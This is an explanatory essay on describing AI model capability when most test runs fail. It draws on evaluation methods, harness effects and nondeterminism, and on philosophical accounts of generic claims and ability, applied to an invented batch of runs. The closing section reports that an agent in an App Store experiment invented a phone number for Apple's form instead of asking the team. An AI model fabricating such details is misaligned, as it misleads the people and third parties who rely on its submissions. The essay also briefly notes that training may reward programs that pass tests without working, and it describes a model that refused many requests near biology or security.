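# How to describe what an AI model can do when most test runs fail

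## Test runs, success rates and the problem of mostly failed samples

Evaluating an AI model means setting it tasks, grading what it produces and drawing conclusions about what it can do. Developers evaluate their models before release, and companies evaluate models before buying them. Governments are also involved. Nine countries and the European Union form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on method. The conclusion of an evaluation is usually a short sentence, such as "this model can repair faults in software", based on many graded attempts. That sentence becomes hard to write when most of the attempts failed.

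Test results made up mostly of failed runs are common, partly because test designers aim for them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that a new benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, start out so hard that the best current models solve only 0.1% to 10% of it. A test that models already pass can't show progress. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise advises that tests of new abilities begin with a low pass rate. Runs can also fail because the test software stopped them halfway or because the tester used an unfinished version of the model.

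### From prompt to grade

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

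A test starts with a task that has defined inputs and a criterion for success. For a coding system, the task might be a bug report from a real software project. The model receives the task as a prompt, which is the text it responds to. A language model by itself only produces text, so longer work also needs a harness, software that supplies the prompt and tools, runs the commands the model writes, limits time and length, and collects the output.

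A grader then compares the result with the criterion. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 bug reports from Python projects, does this with automated software tests. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that worked before. Where possible, graders check what happened and disregard the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

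A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the prompt to the graded result. Other writers call it a trial, a trajectory or a repeat.

The harness can affect the success rate as much as the model does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of its runs in one harness and 34.9% in the other, on the same tasks and at the same temperature. A statement of Devstral-2's success rate on these tasks is therefore incomplete unless it includes the harness.

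Results also depend on which version of the model the tester ran. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Published results do not always come from the released model, the version that users get. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". That checkpoint may well perform like the released model, but a reader of the card cannot check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to record the model version alongside the logs of every run.

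The success rate is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each of N tasks m times, counts the successes c on each task, and computes

success rate = (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + c_N/m) / N.

The technical literature calls this quantity pass@1, to distinguish it from measures that allow a model several tries. When every task is run the same number of times, it equals total successes divided by total runs. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that most researchers run each task only once and report the share of tasks that passed. With one run per task, nobody can see that the model might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

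### Why the same model passes and fails the same task

The obvious reason the same model can get different results on the same task is random sampling. Two runs draw different tokens, their texts diverge, and one of them leads to a solution. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this variation, but in practice it does not.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that answers many users at once groups their requests, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. How busy the server is can therefore change which of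 two nearly equally probable tokens the model produces.

The company sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions in the model's calculations, all 1,000 texts were identical.

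The difference is harmless in a short biography, but it can change the result of a long coding task. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, again at temperature 0, on a small change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked inside a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

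Mixed results of this kind are frequent:

- In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two temperature-0 runs of the same model.
- *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) put twelve models through 73 simulated aircraft emergencies, three times each. Of the 876 pairs of model and task, 268 (30.6%) had both successes and failures.
- In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, and only 12 of them every time.

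*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, warns that two runs through a task set can have nearly the same overall success rate but different results on many individual tasks.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 pairs of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. It argues that ability cannot explain the variation, since the model and task stayed the same, and that a model that can solve a task should solve it consistently. The argument holds for differences between runs of the same pair, but it does not show that ability has no effect on how often a model succeeds. A better model might give the useful continuation a higher probability at every step. It is also disputed whether a model must solve a task consistently to count as able to solve it.

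### What usually happens, what can happen, and what should

Someone with a batch of results may want to know what usually happens, what can happen, or what the model does when it works properly. The answers can differ widely, even for ordinary things.

The best answer to how long a bus takes depends on why someone is asking. Suppose the timetable gives 25 minutes from the station to the hospital, but with roadworks on the route, the trip has taken about 40 minutes on most days this year. Early one holiday morning, with nobody waiting at the stops, a driver did it in 18. A patient with an appointment tomorrow needs the 40-minute figure. The 18-minute trip matters to someone asking whether the bus could ever beat a taxi. For someone thinking of buying a flat on the route and moving in after the roadworks end, 25 minutes is a good answer, even though hardly any trip this year took 25 minutes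 and averaging this year's trips would not produce that number.

Evaluators already distinguish, at least in their written guidance, between what a model usually does and what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. It treats the search for a model's upper limit as a separate exercise, in which testers may revise the prompts as they go. Anthropic contrasts "Can we do this at all?" with "Can we still do this reliably?" A single success mainly helps answer the first question, and even then it should be interpreted with care. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency, notes that one successful run may reflect luck.

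It is harder to define what a model does when it works properly, and testers tend to rely on this idea without naming it. El Filali and Bedar describe servers that silently drop the end of a prompt when it is too long, so the model fails a question it never received. That failure belongs in a record of what happened, but few people would cite it as evidence of what the model can do. Excluding it from that evidence requires some notion of the model working properly, which a success rate does not provide.

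### An invented batch of 1,000 runs

In this invented example, a team tests a coding system on 20 programming tasks, with 50 runs on each. Some runs use an early checkpoint. Others use the released model, but a faulty limit in the harness cuts them off before the model can finish. The rest are valid runs, in which the released model had a fair chance to complete the task, whether or not it succeeded.

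| Part of the batch | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 400 | 4 |
| Released model, cut off by the harness | 200 | 0 |
| Released model, valid runs | 400 | 60 |
| Whole batch | 1,000 | 64 |

The valid runs come to 20 per task, and their successes cluster:

| Tasks | Successes per task, in 20 valid runs | Successes in all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 |

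Three people could summarize the same test results differently without making an arithmetical mistake. One could report that the system succeeded in 6.4% of runs, or 64 out of 1,000. Another could report 15%, counting only the valid runs of the released model, 60 out of 400. The third could report that the model solved 7 of the 20 tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of those valid runs succeeded. But 6.4% makes the system sound as if it hardly works, while 7 out of 20 makes it sound as if it can do about a third of the job.

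The 15% average matches the model's success rate on only four of the twenty tasks. On three others the model succeeded in 80% of runs, and on the remaining thirteen it never succeeded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a system that fails on particular tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random. They propose measuring outcome consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging over the tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs always succeed or always fail, and 0 if they split evenly.

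The valid runs have a consistency score of about 0.80. If the same 60 successes had been spread evenly, three on each task, the success rate would still be 15%, but the consistency score would be only 0.49. Most of the 0.80 comes from the thirteen tasks on which every run failed, so it is not evidence that the model performs well.

A success rate can depend on how testers count tasks in which another model helped. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report from the model-testing company Vals AI, covers a model that often refused requests close to biology or computer security. The testers arranged for other Claude models to step in as fallbacks, which happened on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score there was 22.90% with the assisted tasks graded like any others, and 10.69% with all of them counted as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, counting assisted tasks as failures lowered the score only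 from 85.02% to 79.03%.

Counting runs and counting tasks also give different results in practice. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes experiments with a small coding agent whose original version succeeded in 20.2% of its runs. Across all versions of the agent, 107 of 263 tasks, or 41%, had at least one success. The other 59% had none in 6 to 31 runs per task, and the paper warns that "never" refers only to the runs made. A task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The model may therefore be able to solve some of the thirteen tasks that had no successes in the invented batch.

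The rest of the text asks which of the three figures, 6.4%, 15% or 7 of the 20 tasks, describes the model.

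## What a general claim means when most instances fail

The figures 6.4%, 15% and 7 of 20 are counts, but a sentence such as "this model writes working programs" contains no number, and it is unclear which count, if any, would make it true. Linguists and philosophers call a general statement with no stated quantity a generic claim. They have disagreed since the 1970s about what makes such claims true, and some of their best-known examples are claims that people accept even though most instances fail.

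### Why no percentage fits

People accept "ducks lay eggs" even though only mature females lay eggs, and they make up fewer than half of all ducks. People reject "ducks are female", which is true of more ducks because it also includes females too young to lay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives more extreme examples. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% of books are. A minimum percentage therefore can't explain which general claims people accept, since any minimum low enough for the mosquito claim would also allow the paperback claim.

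"Books are paperbacks" is false, but adding "usually" makes it true. A generic claim such as "ravens are black" also can't answer the question "how many ravens are black?", whereas "most" or "all" can.

"This model writes working programs" has a single thing as its subject and generalizes over occasions. The closest example in the literature is "Mary smokes after work". Linguists call such sentences habituals, and many analyse them like generic claims, with an unspoken operator that connects a set of occasions to what happens on them. For the model, the occasions would be runs in which somebody asks it for a program, so each run in the batch would correspond to one duck in a generic claim about ducks.

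### Turtles and umbrella jellies

"Turtles grow old" is the example closest to a batch of mostly failed runs. Nickel (2008), in *Generics and the Ways of Normality*, points out that it is true even though predators kill most turtles almost as soon as they hatch. These deaths are a stable part of how turtles live, not a run of bad luck that will even out over time.

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson makes the same point with an invented animal. A biologist finds an unknown jellyfish, names it the umbrella jelly and writes a monograph about it. According to the monograph, the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into a medusa, the adult form, which lays hundreds of eggs. Since the population has stayed at roughly the same size for generations, only a tiny fraction of the eggs can have completed the life cycle that the monograph describes.

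The monograph is still correct. Thompson calls its sentences natural-historical judgments and takes them to describe a form of life, not to summarize what has happened to its members. They use a timeless present ("the egg develops"). The monograph can give the number of tentacles as 144 even though 144 has probably never been the average. The sentences also form a system in which each helps explain others by showing what a part or stage is for.

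Almost every egg dies early, so a critic might ask why "the egg develops into a polyp" belongs in the monograph and "the egg dies early" does not. Thompson's remarks about function suggest the reason is that no part of the jelly works to bring about early death, though early death may help explain why the adult lays so many eggs.

Natural-historical judgments also give us a standard for judging individuals. An umbrella jelly with a missing tentacle has a defect. The first specimen looked badly deformed to the biologist because he or she took it for a cross jelly, a species already known, when it was in fact a sound umbrella jelly. Thompson adds that we can also apply standards other than that of the kind. A tree may be deformed as a Japanese black pine and still win a prize as a bonsai.

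An egg may fail to become an adult because it was defective, or it may have been sound until something ate it. A count of failures includes both kinds of egg. A count of failed runs can likewise combine failures caused by the model with failures caused by something outside it.

### Majority views and Cohen's probabilities

According to majority views, generic claims are about what mostly happens, once we count the right instances. If someone painted every raven white today, "ravens are black" would remain true, so the count has to include ravens over a long stretch of time. Most mammals never give birth, because they are male, immature or infertile, so "mammals give birth to live young" must be about only some mammals.

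Cohen, in *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability*, develops this approach in detail. For a kind K and a property F, the claim "Ks are F" is true if and only if

P(F | K and A) > 0.5,

where A is the condition of having either F or one of its relevant alternatives. The alternatives to giving birth to live young are other ways of reproducing, such as laying eggs, so mammals that do not reproduce drop out of the calculation. Probability here means long-run frequency, over possible continuations of history in which things go on much as they have so far.

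Cohen adds a condition called homogeneity. The probability must exceed 0.5 in every part of the kind, for every way of dividing the kind that seems relevant to the speaker. "Books are paperbacks" fails this condition because most detective stories are paperbacks and most reference books are not. "Mammals are female" fails because no male mammal is female. When the parts differ like this, Cohen regards the sentence as unacceptable and hesitates to call it false.

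This account wrongly implies that "turtles grow old" is not true, because most hatchlings do not grow old and the probability is therefore below 0.5. Cohen does explain a related case. Most crocodiles die before they are two weeks old, but people reject "crocodiles die before they attain an age of two weeks". If we divide crocodiles by age, the claim is false of all those already older than two weeks. The same reasoning does not explain why "turtles grow old" is true. A defender could restrict the claim to turtles that escape predators, but would then have to explain why it excludes deaths from predation and not other early deaths.

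Since a defender may treat turtles as an isolated exception, Nickel puts more weight on "cats are black, white and ginger". The sentence is true, but none of these colours belongs to most cats. Reading "and" as "or" does not solve the problem, because it would make the false sentence "cats are black, white, ginger and paisley" true. If most cats are black, white or ginger, then most cats are also black, white, ginger or paisley. Leslie (2007), in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind*, objects that homogeneity is also too strict, because it rules out "lions have manes" on the grounds that no lioness has one.

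For cases like the mosquitoes, Cohen allows a second, comparative way for a generic claim to be true. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true in this sense because a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an insect picked at random. Leslie asks us to suppose that fleas carried the virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and multiplied until they vastly outnumbered all other insects. A mosquito would then be less likely to carry it than a random insect, but nothing about mosquitoes would have changed, and the claim would still seem true.

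### Normal worlds

In another group of theories, whether a general claim is true depends on what would happen if things went normally. Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier developed a version in which "Ks are F" is true if and only if each K would be F in the circumstances most normal for it. A three-legged dog is then not a counterexample to "dogs have four legs", because it would have four legs in those circumstances.

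The simplest form of this view, in which we imagine a world where nature takes its normal course, fails because predation is a stable part of that course. Most turtle hatchlings would die in that world too. A defender can reply that Asher and his colleagues ask what is normal for each individual with respect to the property in question, and that a normal lifespan for a turtle is long. That may be right, but "normal" then no longer means the ordinary course of nature, and the defender has to explain what it does mean.

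The claim "ducks lay eggs" is also difficult to explain because, as Leslie notes, a male duck does not lay eggs even in the most normal circumstances. Restricting the claim to female ducks would explain why it is true, but the same restriction would wrongly make "ducks are female" true.

Cohen raises a practical difficulty for claims about normal worlds. We can observe only the actual world, which is not normal in every respect, so it is unclear how observations could support such claims. A claim about long-run frequency is easier to support, since a longer record justifies more confidence in it.

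### Nickel's inductive targets

Nickel's own account starts from what an inquirer wants to learn. Members of a kind have underlying features, such as a turtle's metabolism or a raven's genes, and many influences affect how those features show themselves. The inquirer concentrates on one feature, which Nickel calls the inductive target, and takes some influences into account while setting others aside. A generic claim describes how the feature shows itself under the influences taken into account. "Turtles grow old" is about the turtle's metabolism, with predation set aside. Cats' genes produce several colours, so a cat can be normally coloured in several ways, and none of them has to be the most common.

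Whether a general claim is true can depend on what people set aside when they discuss it. Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders then cut into points. "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a discussion of how dogs evolved, where the cutting doesn't count, but false in a discussion of dog breeding.

Lavin (2019), in *Normality Judgments*, argues that Nickel's account risks being circular. In later work, Nickel lets experts such as biologists decide which kinds of explanation make a feature normal. But a biologist who separates ordinary colour variants from albinism may already be relying on an idea of what is normal. Nickel (2008) acknowledges that the account needs a general theory of inquiry but defers it. The account explains how "turtles grow old" can be true, but it does not settle what an inquirer is entitled to set aside.

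### Leslie and Sterken

Leslie traces generic claims to a basic way of generalizing that children have before they master words such as "all" and "most". If a property belongs to a characteristic dimension of the kind, as laying eggs belongs to how animals reproduce, only some members need to have it. A few cases are also enough if the property is striking or dangerous and the other members are disposed to have it. Otherwise, most members must have it. In every case, the exceptions must simply lack the property, rather than have an equally vivid alternative. "Books are paperbacks" fails this condition because other books are hardbacks.

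Asher objected that this leaves out which inferences a generic claim supports. Leslie replied that the generic form alone supports hardly any. For example, ducks lay eggs, but we can't conclude, or even reasonably guess, that Beaky lays eggs just because Beaky is a duck.

The philosopher Rachel Sterken holds that the meaning of a generic claim changes with the context. Parents who teach a child "cats are black" seem to be talking about all cats. But if a pupil says it when the teacher asks what colours cats come in, the claim is true as long as some cats are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this makes the meaning too flexible, since "tigers don't have stripes" is false whatever the speaker intends.

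Nickel explains the classroom case without supposing that the sentence changes meaning. "Cats are black" only requires black to be one of the normal colours for cats. Listeners usually infer that it is the only one, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned the others. In the classroom, the pupil is giving a partial answer, so nobody draws that inference.

### What "normal" could rest on

Frequency is the easiest way to judge what is normal because it can be measured, but it gives the wrong answer for turtles, most of which die young.

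For Lavin, a feature is normal for a kind if and only if being a member of that kind explains why an individual has it. An animal has four legs because it is a dog, so having four legs is normal for dogs. A scar that someone got by running into a table is not normal for humans, because being human does not explain it. The explanation also has to be direct. A runner might trip over someone lying in a field because people are solid, but tripping runners is not a normal human trait. Lavin also applies the account to habituals, which are claims about an individual over time, such as that a man is normally in his office by 2 p.m.

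Lavin defends "because it is a dog" as an explanation on the grounds that it fully answers one kind of question, even though it leaves others open, such as how legs develop. On this view, an exception needs its own explanation. For example, if a nail gun does not fire when someone pulls the trigger, it may be broken or out of nails.

Normality could also rest on function, meaning what a thing is supposed to do. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, surveys theories that derive functions from history. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this explains why animals still have them. Tools get their functions from people's choices. A corkscrew can happen to be useful for holding a door open, but that is not its function. A thing can have a function it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological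 Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin.

A thing may seldom perform its function even when nothing is wrong with it. Sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs, but very few do. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed a leading theory of function, defines normal conditions as those that explain how earlier things of the same type performed the function when they succeeded. These conditions may be rare. In this sense, escaping predators would be a normal condition for a turtle's growth, although most turtles do not escape.

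Historical theories have the problem that a heart in a world that began five minutes ago would have no function, although it would pump blood just as well. Rubner also describes theories that avoid this problem by using present probabilities, such as the probability that a sperm fertilizes an egg, given that the sperm contributes to survival or reproduction at all. That probability is very high, even though very few sperm fertilize an egg.

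### Whether the invented model writes working programs

These philosophers developed their accounts for animals, people and tools. The verdicts below apply those accounts to an AI model and are not the philosophers' own. They concern the 400 valid runs in the invented batch, of which the released model succeeded in 60.

| Account | Is "this model writes working programs" true? |
|---|---|
| Cohen, more than half | No. The success rate is 15%, and it exceeds half on only three of the 20 tasks. |
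| Cohen, comparative | Only if the model does better than other models in every relevant group of tasks. |
| Normal worlds | No. The valid runs already had fair conditions, and 340 of them failed. |
| Nickel | Yes, if working programs are one of the model's normal results. |
| Thompson | Only if the model belongs to a kind whose description includes writing working programs. |
| Leslie | Yes, if programming is characteristic of such models and a faulty program counts as a mere lack of success. |
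| Sterken | It depends on what the speaker recognizably means. |
| Lavin | Plausibly for the three tasks with an 80% success rate. Elsewhere being this model explains the failures better. |
| Selected function | Yes, if this means that the model is supposed to write them. |

The result of Cohen's formula depends heavily on which runs we count. The alternatives to writing a working program presumably include writing a faulty one, but the 200 runs that the harness cut off produced no finished program, so we exclude them. The model succeeded in 64 of the remaining 800 runs, or 8%. Excluding the early checkpoint as well raises the rate to 15%. The claim becomes true only if we restrict it to tasks like the three on which the model succeeded in 48 of 60 runs. If the division by task is relevant, Cohen's account would make the unrestricted claim unacceptable, because the model's success rate is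 above 50% on only some of the tasks.

The sentence is easiest to accept on accounts that let us set failures aside. The turtle example supports setting aside the 200 cut-off runs, but it gives no reason to ignore the 340 valid runs that failed. A hatchling eaten by a predator may have had everything it needed to grow old. The cut-off runs are similar, since the harness stopped the model before it could finish. In the failed valid runs, nothing outside the model stopped it. These runs are more like hatchlings that escape every predator and still die young, and if most turtles did that, "turtles grow old" would be false.

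The software draws the tokens, but the model supplies the probabilities, so random sampling is only weakly comparable to the predator, even though one unlucky token can ruin a run. On four of the tasks the model succeeded in only three runs out of 20, so on those tasks the successes needed luck, rather than the failures.

Nickel's account allows the sentence to be true in a weak sense, as "cats are black" is true in the classroom. But a seller who uses it without mentioning the failures invites customers to infer that working programs are the only normal result. Under Leslie's rule for dangerous properties, a generic claim can also serve as a warning. If a model deleted users' files in 1% of its runs, "this model deletes files" could well be acceptable, provided that the model was also disposed to delete them in the other runs.

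### Where a norm for a model could come from

A model has no species or life cycle, but that alone does not rule out natural-historical judgments about it, since Thompson compares them to a linguist's statements about a language. "This word means snow" is also general and timeless, and it sets a standard for individual speakers. But biologists and linguists can learn the standard for a species or language by studying its many members or speakers. A released model is a single set of parameters, and its early checkpoints are not obviously young members of its kind. Its standard would have to come from another source, such as its design purpose, its training or its users' interests. The arguments about each source again extend the philosophers' work to a new case.

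Tools get their functions from the purpose they were designed for, and people accept claims about what tools do on slight evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary machine, the Orange-Crusher-2000. The claim "Orange-Crusher-2000s crush oranges" may be acceptable even if few of them do. Likewise, if a developer built a model to write software, that purpose gives us a reason to call a faulty program a failure.

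A model's purpose is not evidence of its performance. Cohen distinguishes two readings of "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica". If Mary lets the mail pile up, the sentence is still true as a statement of her duties but false as a description of what she does. A developer can make "this model writes working programs" true in the first sense by deciding what the model is for, and no test result could refute it. An evaluator needs the second sense. Many models also have no single purpose, because their developers sell them for general use.

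Some philosophers hold that learning can create functions, and Millikan suggests that a new thing can take its function from the mechanism that produced it. If a developer's training process rewarded working programs, the model has something like a history of selection for writing them. The normal conditions for writing programs would then include the tools and length limits the model had during training, so a tester could argue that a much shorter limit was unfair.

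But training may have rewarded programs for passing tests, and a program can pass a test without working. The model's training history may then fit both "writes working programs" and "writes programs that pass tests". Rubner describes a similar problem for theories of the mind, where a function may not be specific enough to settle exactly what a mental state represents. Outside testers also often know little about the training. And a model with identical parameters that came about by chance would have no history of selection, but it would perform the same in every test. A claim about what the trained model can do should be equally true of the chance copy.

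**The user's interest.** In Nickel's Doberman example, the question being asked can determine which influences matter. A company can set aside the 200 cut-off runs if it plans to use the model in a harness without the faulty limit, but not if it has to use the same harness, because the limit will stop its runs too. The user's interest also works as a norm for general-purpose models, and applying it doesn't require knowing how the developer trained them.

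The weakness of this norm is that people can choose their interest after seeing the results. Somebody who wanted a better figure could claim to be interested only in the three tasks that went well. The remedy is to state the question and the grounds for excluding runs before looking at the grades. The user's interest then determines which runs count, and the answer depends on the results of those runs. This norm is the most useful one for evaluation because a tester can write it down and a reader can check whether the tester followed it.

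A high failure rate can be acceptable, depending on what the user needs. A company might have the model write hundreds of programs for each task, then test them all automatically and keep one that works. The company gets what it needs even though most of the programs fail, much as the umbrella jelly survives although most of its eggs do not. But a user who asks the invented model for one program, and has no way to test it, would have received a failure in 85% of the valid runs.

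## What one success shows

A seller who can't truthfully say that the invented model usually writes working programs may say instead that it *can* write them, and show the customer one of the 60 that worked. This is hard to dispute because doing something seems to show the ability to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that inference is valid, and even those who defend it think it proves less than the seller needs.

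### Success and control

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, uses the name Success for the inference that anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. One argument for it is that denying it sounds contradictory, as when someone says that a girl can't hit the bullseye but might try and succeed.

The girl is Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If her next dart hits the bullseye, then according to Success, she was able to hit it on that throw. Many philosophers disagree, because they think that being able to do something requires control over it, and Susie's hit was a fluke. Anthony Kenny, who introduced the hopeless darts player in 1976, gave a similar example about spelling. He was never sure whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about i before e, so he guessed, and was right half the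 time. He argued that each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it.

In Kenny's other famous case, Alice shuffles a pack of cards, puts it face down and draws a card without looking. Kenny holds that "Alice can draw a red card" and "Alice can draw a black card" are both false, since she has no control over the colour. But suppose she needs a heart or a club to win, so that she is trying for both colours. Every card is red or black, so whichever colour she draws, she will have tried to draw it and succeeded. If Success is valid, one of the two sentences must therefore be true.

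### The chance of being able

Mandelkern tries to settle the dispute by asking how probable these sentences are. Intuitively, the chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at 3 p.m. is one in a thousand. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because we know that Susie has no control over where the dart goes.

The same judgments support Success. When one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. So if Success is valid, the chance that someone is able to do a thing should be at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed, and it is in all of Mandelkern's examples.

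Mandelkern uses an example to separate the chance that someone can do something from the chance that she will do it. Ginger, a basketball player, makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being sent on to take one. The chance that she will make the shot is 2%, but the chance that she can make it still seems to be 10%. The distinction matters for Susie because a critic could say that people asked about her ability are really estimating the chance that she will hit the bullseye.

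When we apply the argument to the cards, each of Kenny's sentences has a probability of 50%. One of them is true, and nobody knows which. The only reason not to assert either is that neither is probable enough.

The evidence is Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, and people are often wrong about probabilities. Mandelkern replies that people usually give up such errors once someone explains them, and that no explanation seems able to change our answer about Susie. That is a fair reply, and defenders of control rely on intuitions too.

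We can apply Success to an AI model without deciding whether models try to do things. In Mandelkern's example, "this elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds", the one who tries is whoever loads the elevator. If there is a 70% chance that the cable will hold, there is a 70% chance that the sentence is true. For a model, the one who tries is the user who sends the prompt. One successful run then shows that the model was able to complete that task on that run, but this adds very little to the grade.

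A much weaker meaning of "can" makes the word useless for evaluation. On some theories, people can do whatever is compatible with their features and circumstances. Susie can then certainly hit the bullseye, since nothing rules it out. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, the model could produce any text that fits within the length limit. In this sense, even a very poor model can write a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof, and no test could show otherwise.

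Mandelkern describes a case where "can" could have either meaning. Jim faces ten buttons and doesn't know which one turns on the autopilot. The chance that he can turn it on is one in ten if we mean that he would succeed if he tried. It is 100% if we mean that one of the buttons he could press would turn it on. An evaluator needs the first meaning because a user, like Jim, doesn't know in advance which text is the right one.

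### A good enough chance

A third group of philosophers defines ability by a minimum chance of success rather than by control. Malte Willer suggests that being able to do something means having a good chance of succeeding if one tries. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, analyses ability as success in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. This allows for degrees of ability, and what counts as sufficient can vary with the context. For example, a 15% chance of success is high enough to concern a safe's owner when someone tries to open it, but too low to qualify someone as a pilot when the task is landing a plane.

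In the invented batch, the model would count as able to do the three tasks on which it succeeded in 80% of valid runs. Whether it would also count as able to do the four tasks with a 15% success rate depends on what is at stake.

Mandelkern objects that any reasonable minimum would make it certain that Susie can't hit the bullseye on her next throw, when she might be able to. This objection is about a single throw, and philosophers distinguish the specific ability to do something on one particular occasion from the general ability to do that kind of thing. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, say that general abilities concern what someone can do across a large range of circumstances. A gymnast who is drunk tonight still has the general ability to do a handstand.

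Mandelkern defends Success only for specific abilities and expects everyone to agree that it fails for general ones. For example, if Susie hits one bullseye, that doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general. Those who think ability requires control or a good chance of success deny that a fluke is enough, so both sides accept that one success does not establish a general ability.

A single failure doesn't rule out a general ability either. Vetter and Jaster ask whether someone who tries to pick up a coin and lets it slip was unable to pick it up. Even if we say the person was unable to at that moment, they can still pick up coins in general.

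One successful run doesn't support a general claim about how an AI model will do on further runs of the same task or on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose the seller shows a working program from one of the tasks with three successes in 20 runs. Only two of the other 19 runs on that task succeeded, and the model never succeeded on 13 of the 20 tasks. Saying "This model can write working programs" could lead the customer to expect success both on further runs of that task and on other tasks.

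How much a success tells us about the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If Susie throws once and hits the bullseye, we should suspect that she is better than we thought, because a one-in-a-thousand player rarely hits on a given throw. If her father films 1,000 throws and posts the best one, the video could look identical, but such a player would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one bullseye. With 3,000 throws, the chance would be 95%.

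### Tests that consist of one long run

Some evaluators deliberately test a system on a single task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for "open-world evaluations", which are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that testers run once or a few times. People may help the system past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and afterwards they read the logs closely instead of relying on an overall score.

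Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Finding out the best a system can do takes a lot of money and attention per attempt. An experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Benchmarks can also understate what a system can do, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks it from using a web page. And since abilities that AI shows only under favourable conditions may soon become common, they think a single success can give governments and companies useful early warning.

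In their own experiment, the researchers asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, such as certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and compliance forms. After two dry runs that stopped before submission, they made one full run. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

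People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a harness crash. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth as avoidable. It happened because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. They attribute this to poor memory management, not a missing capability. That is debatable, because keeping track of login details is part of getting an app through a ten-day review.

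The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The other $975 or so went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Someone who knew only the total could overestimate the cost of producing another app by a factor of 40.

The logs and the app also showed problems that the result "published" alone would have left out. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

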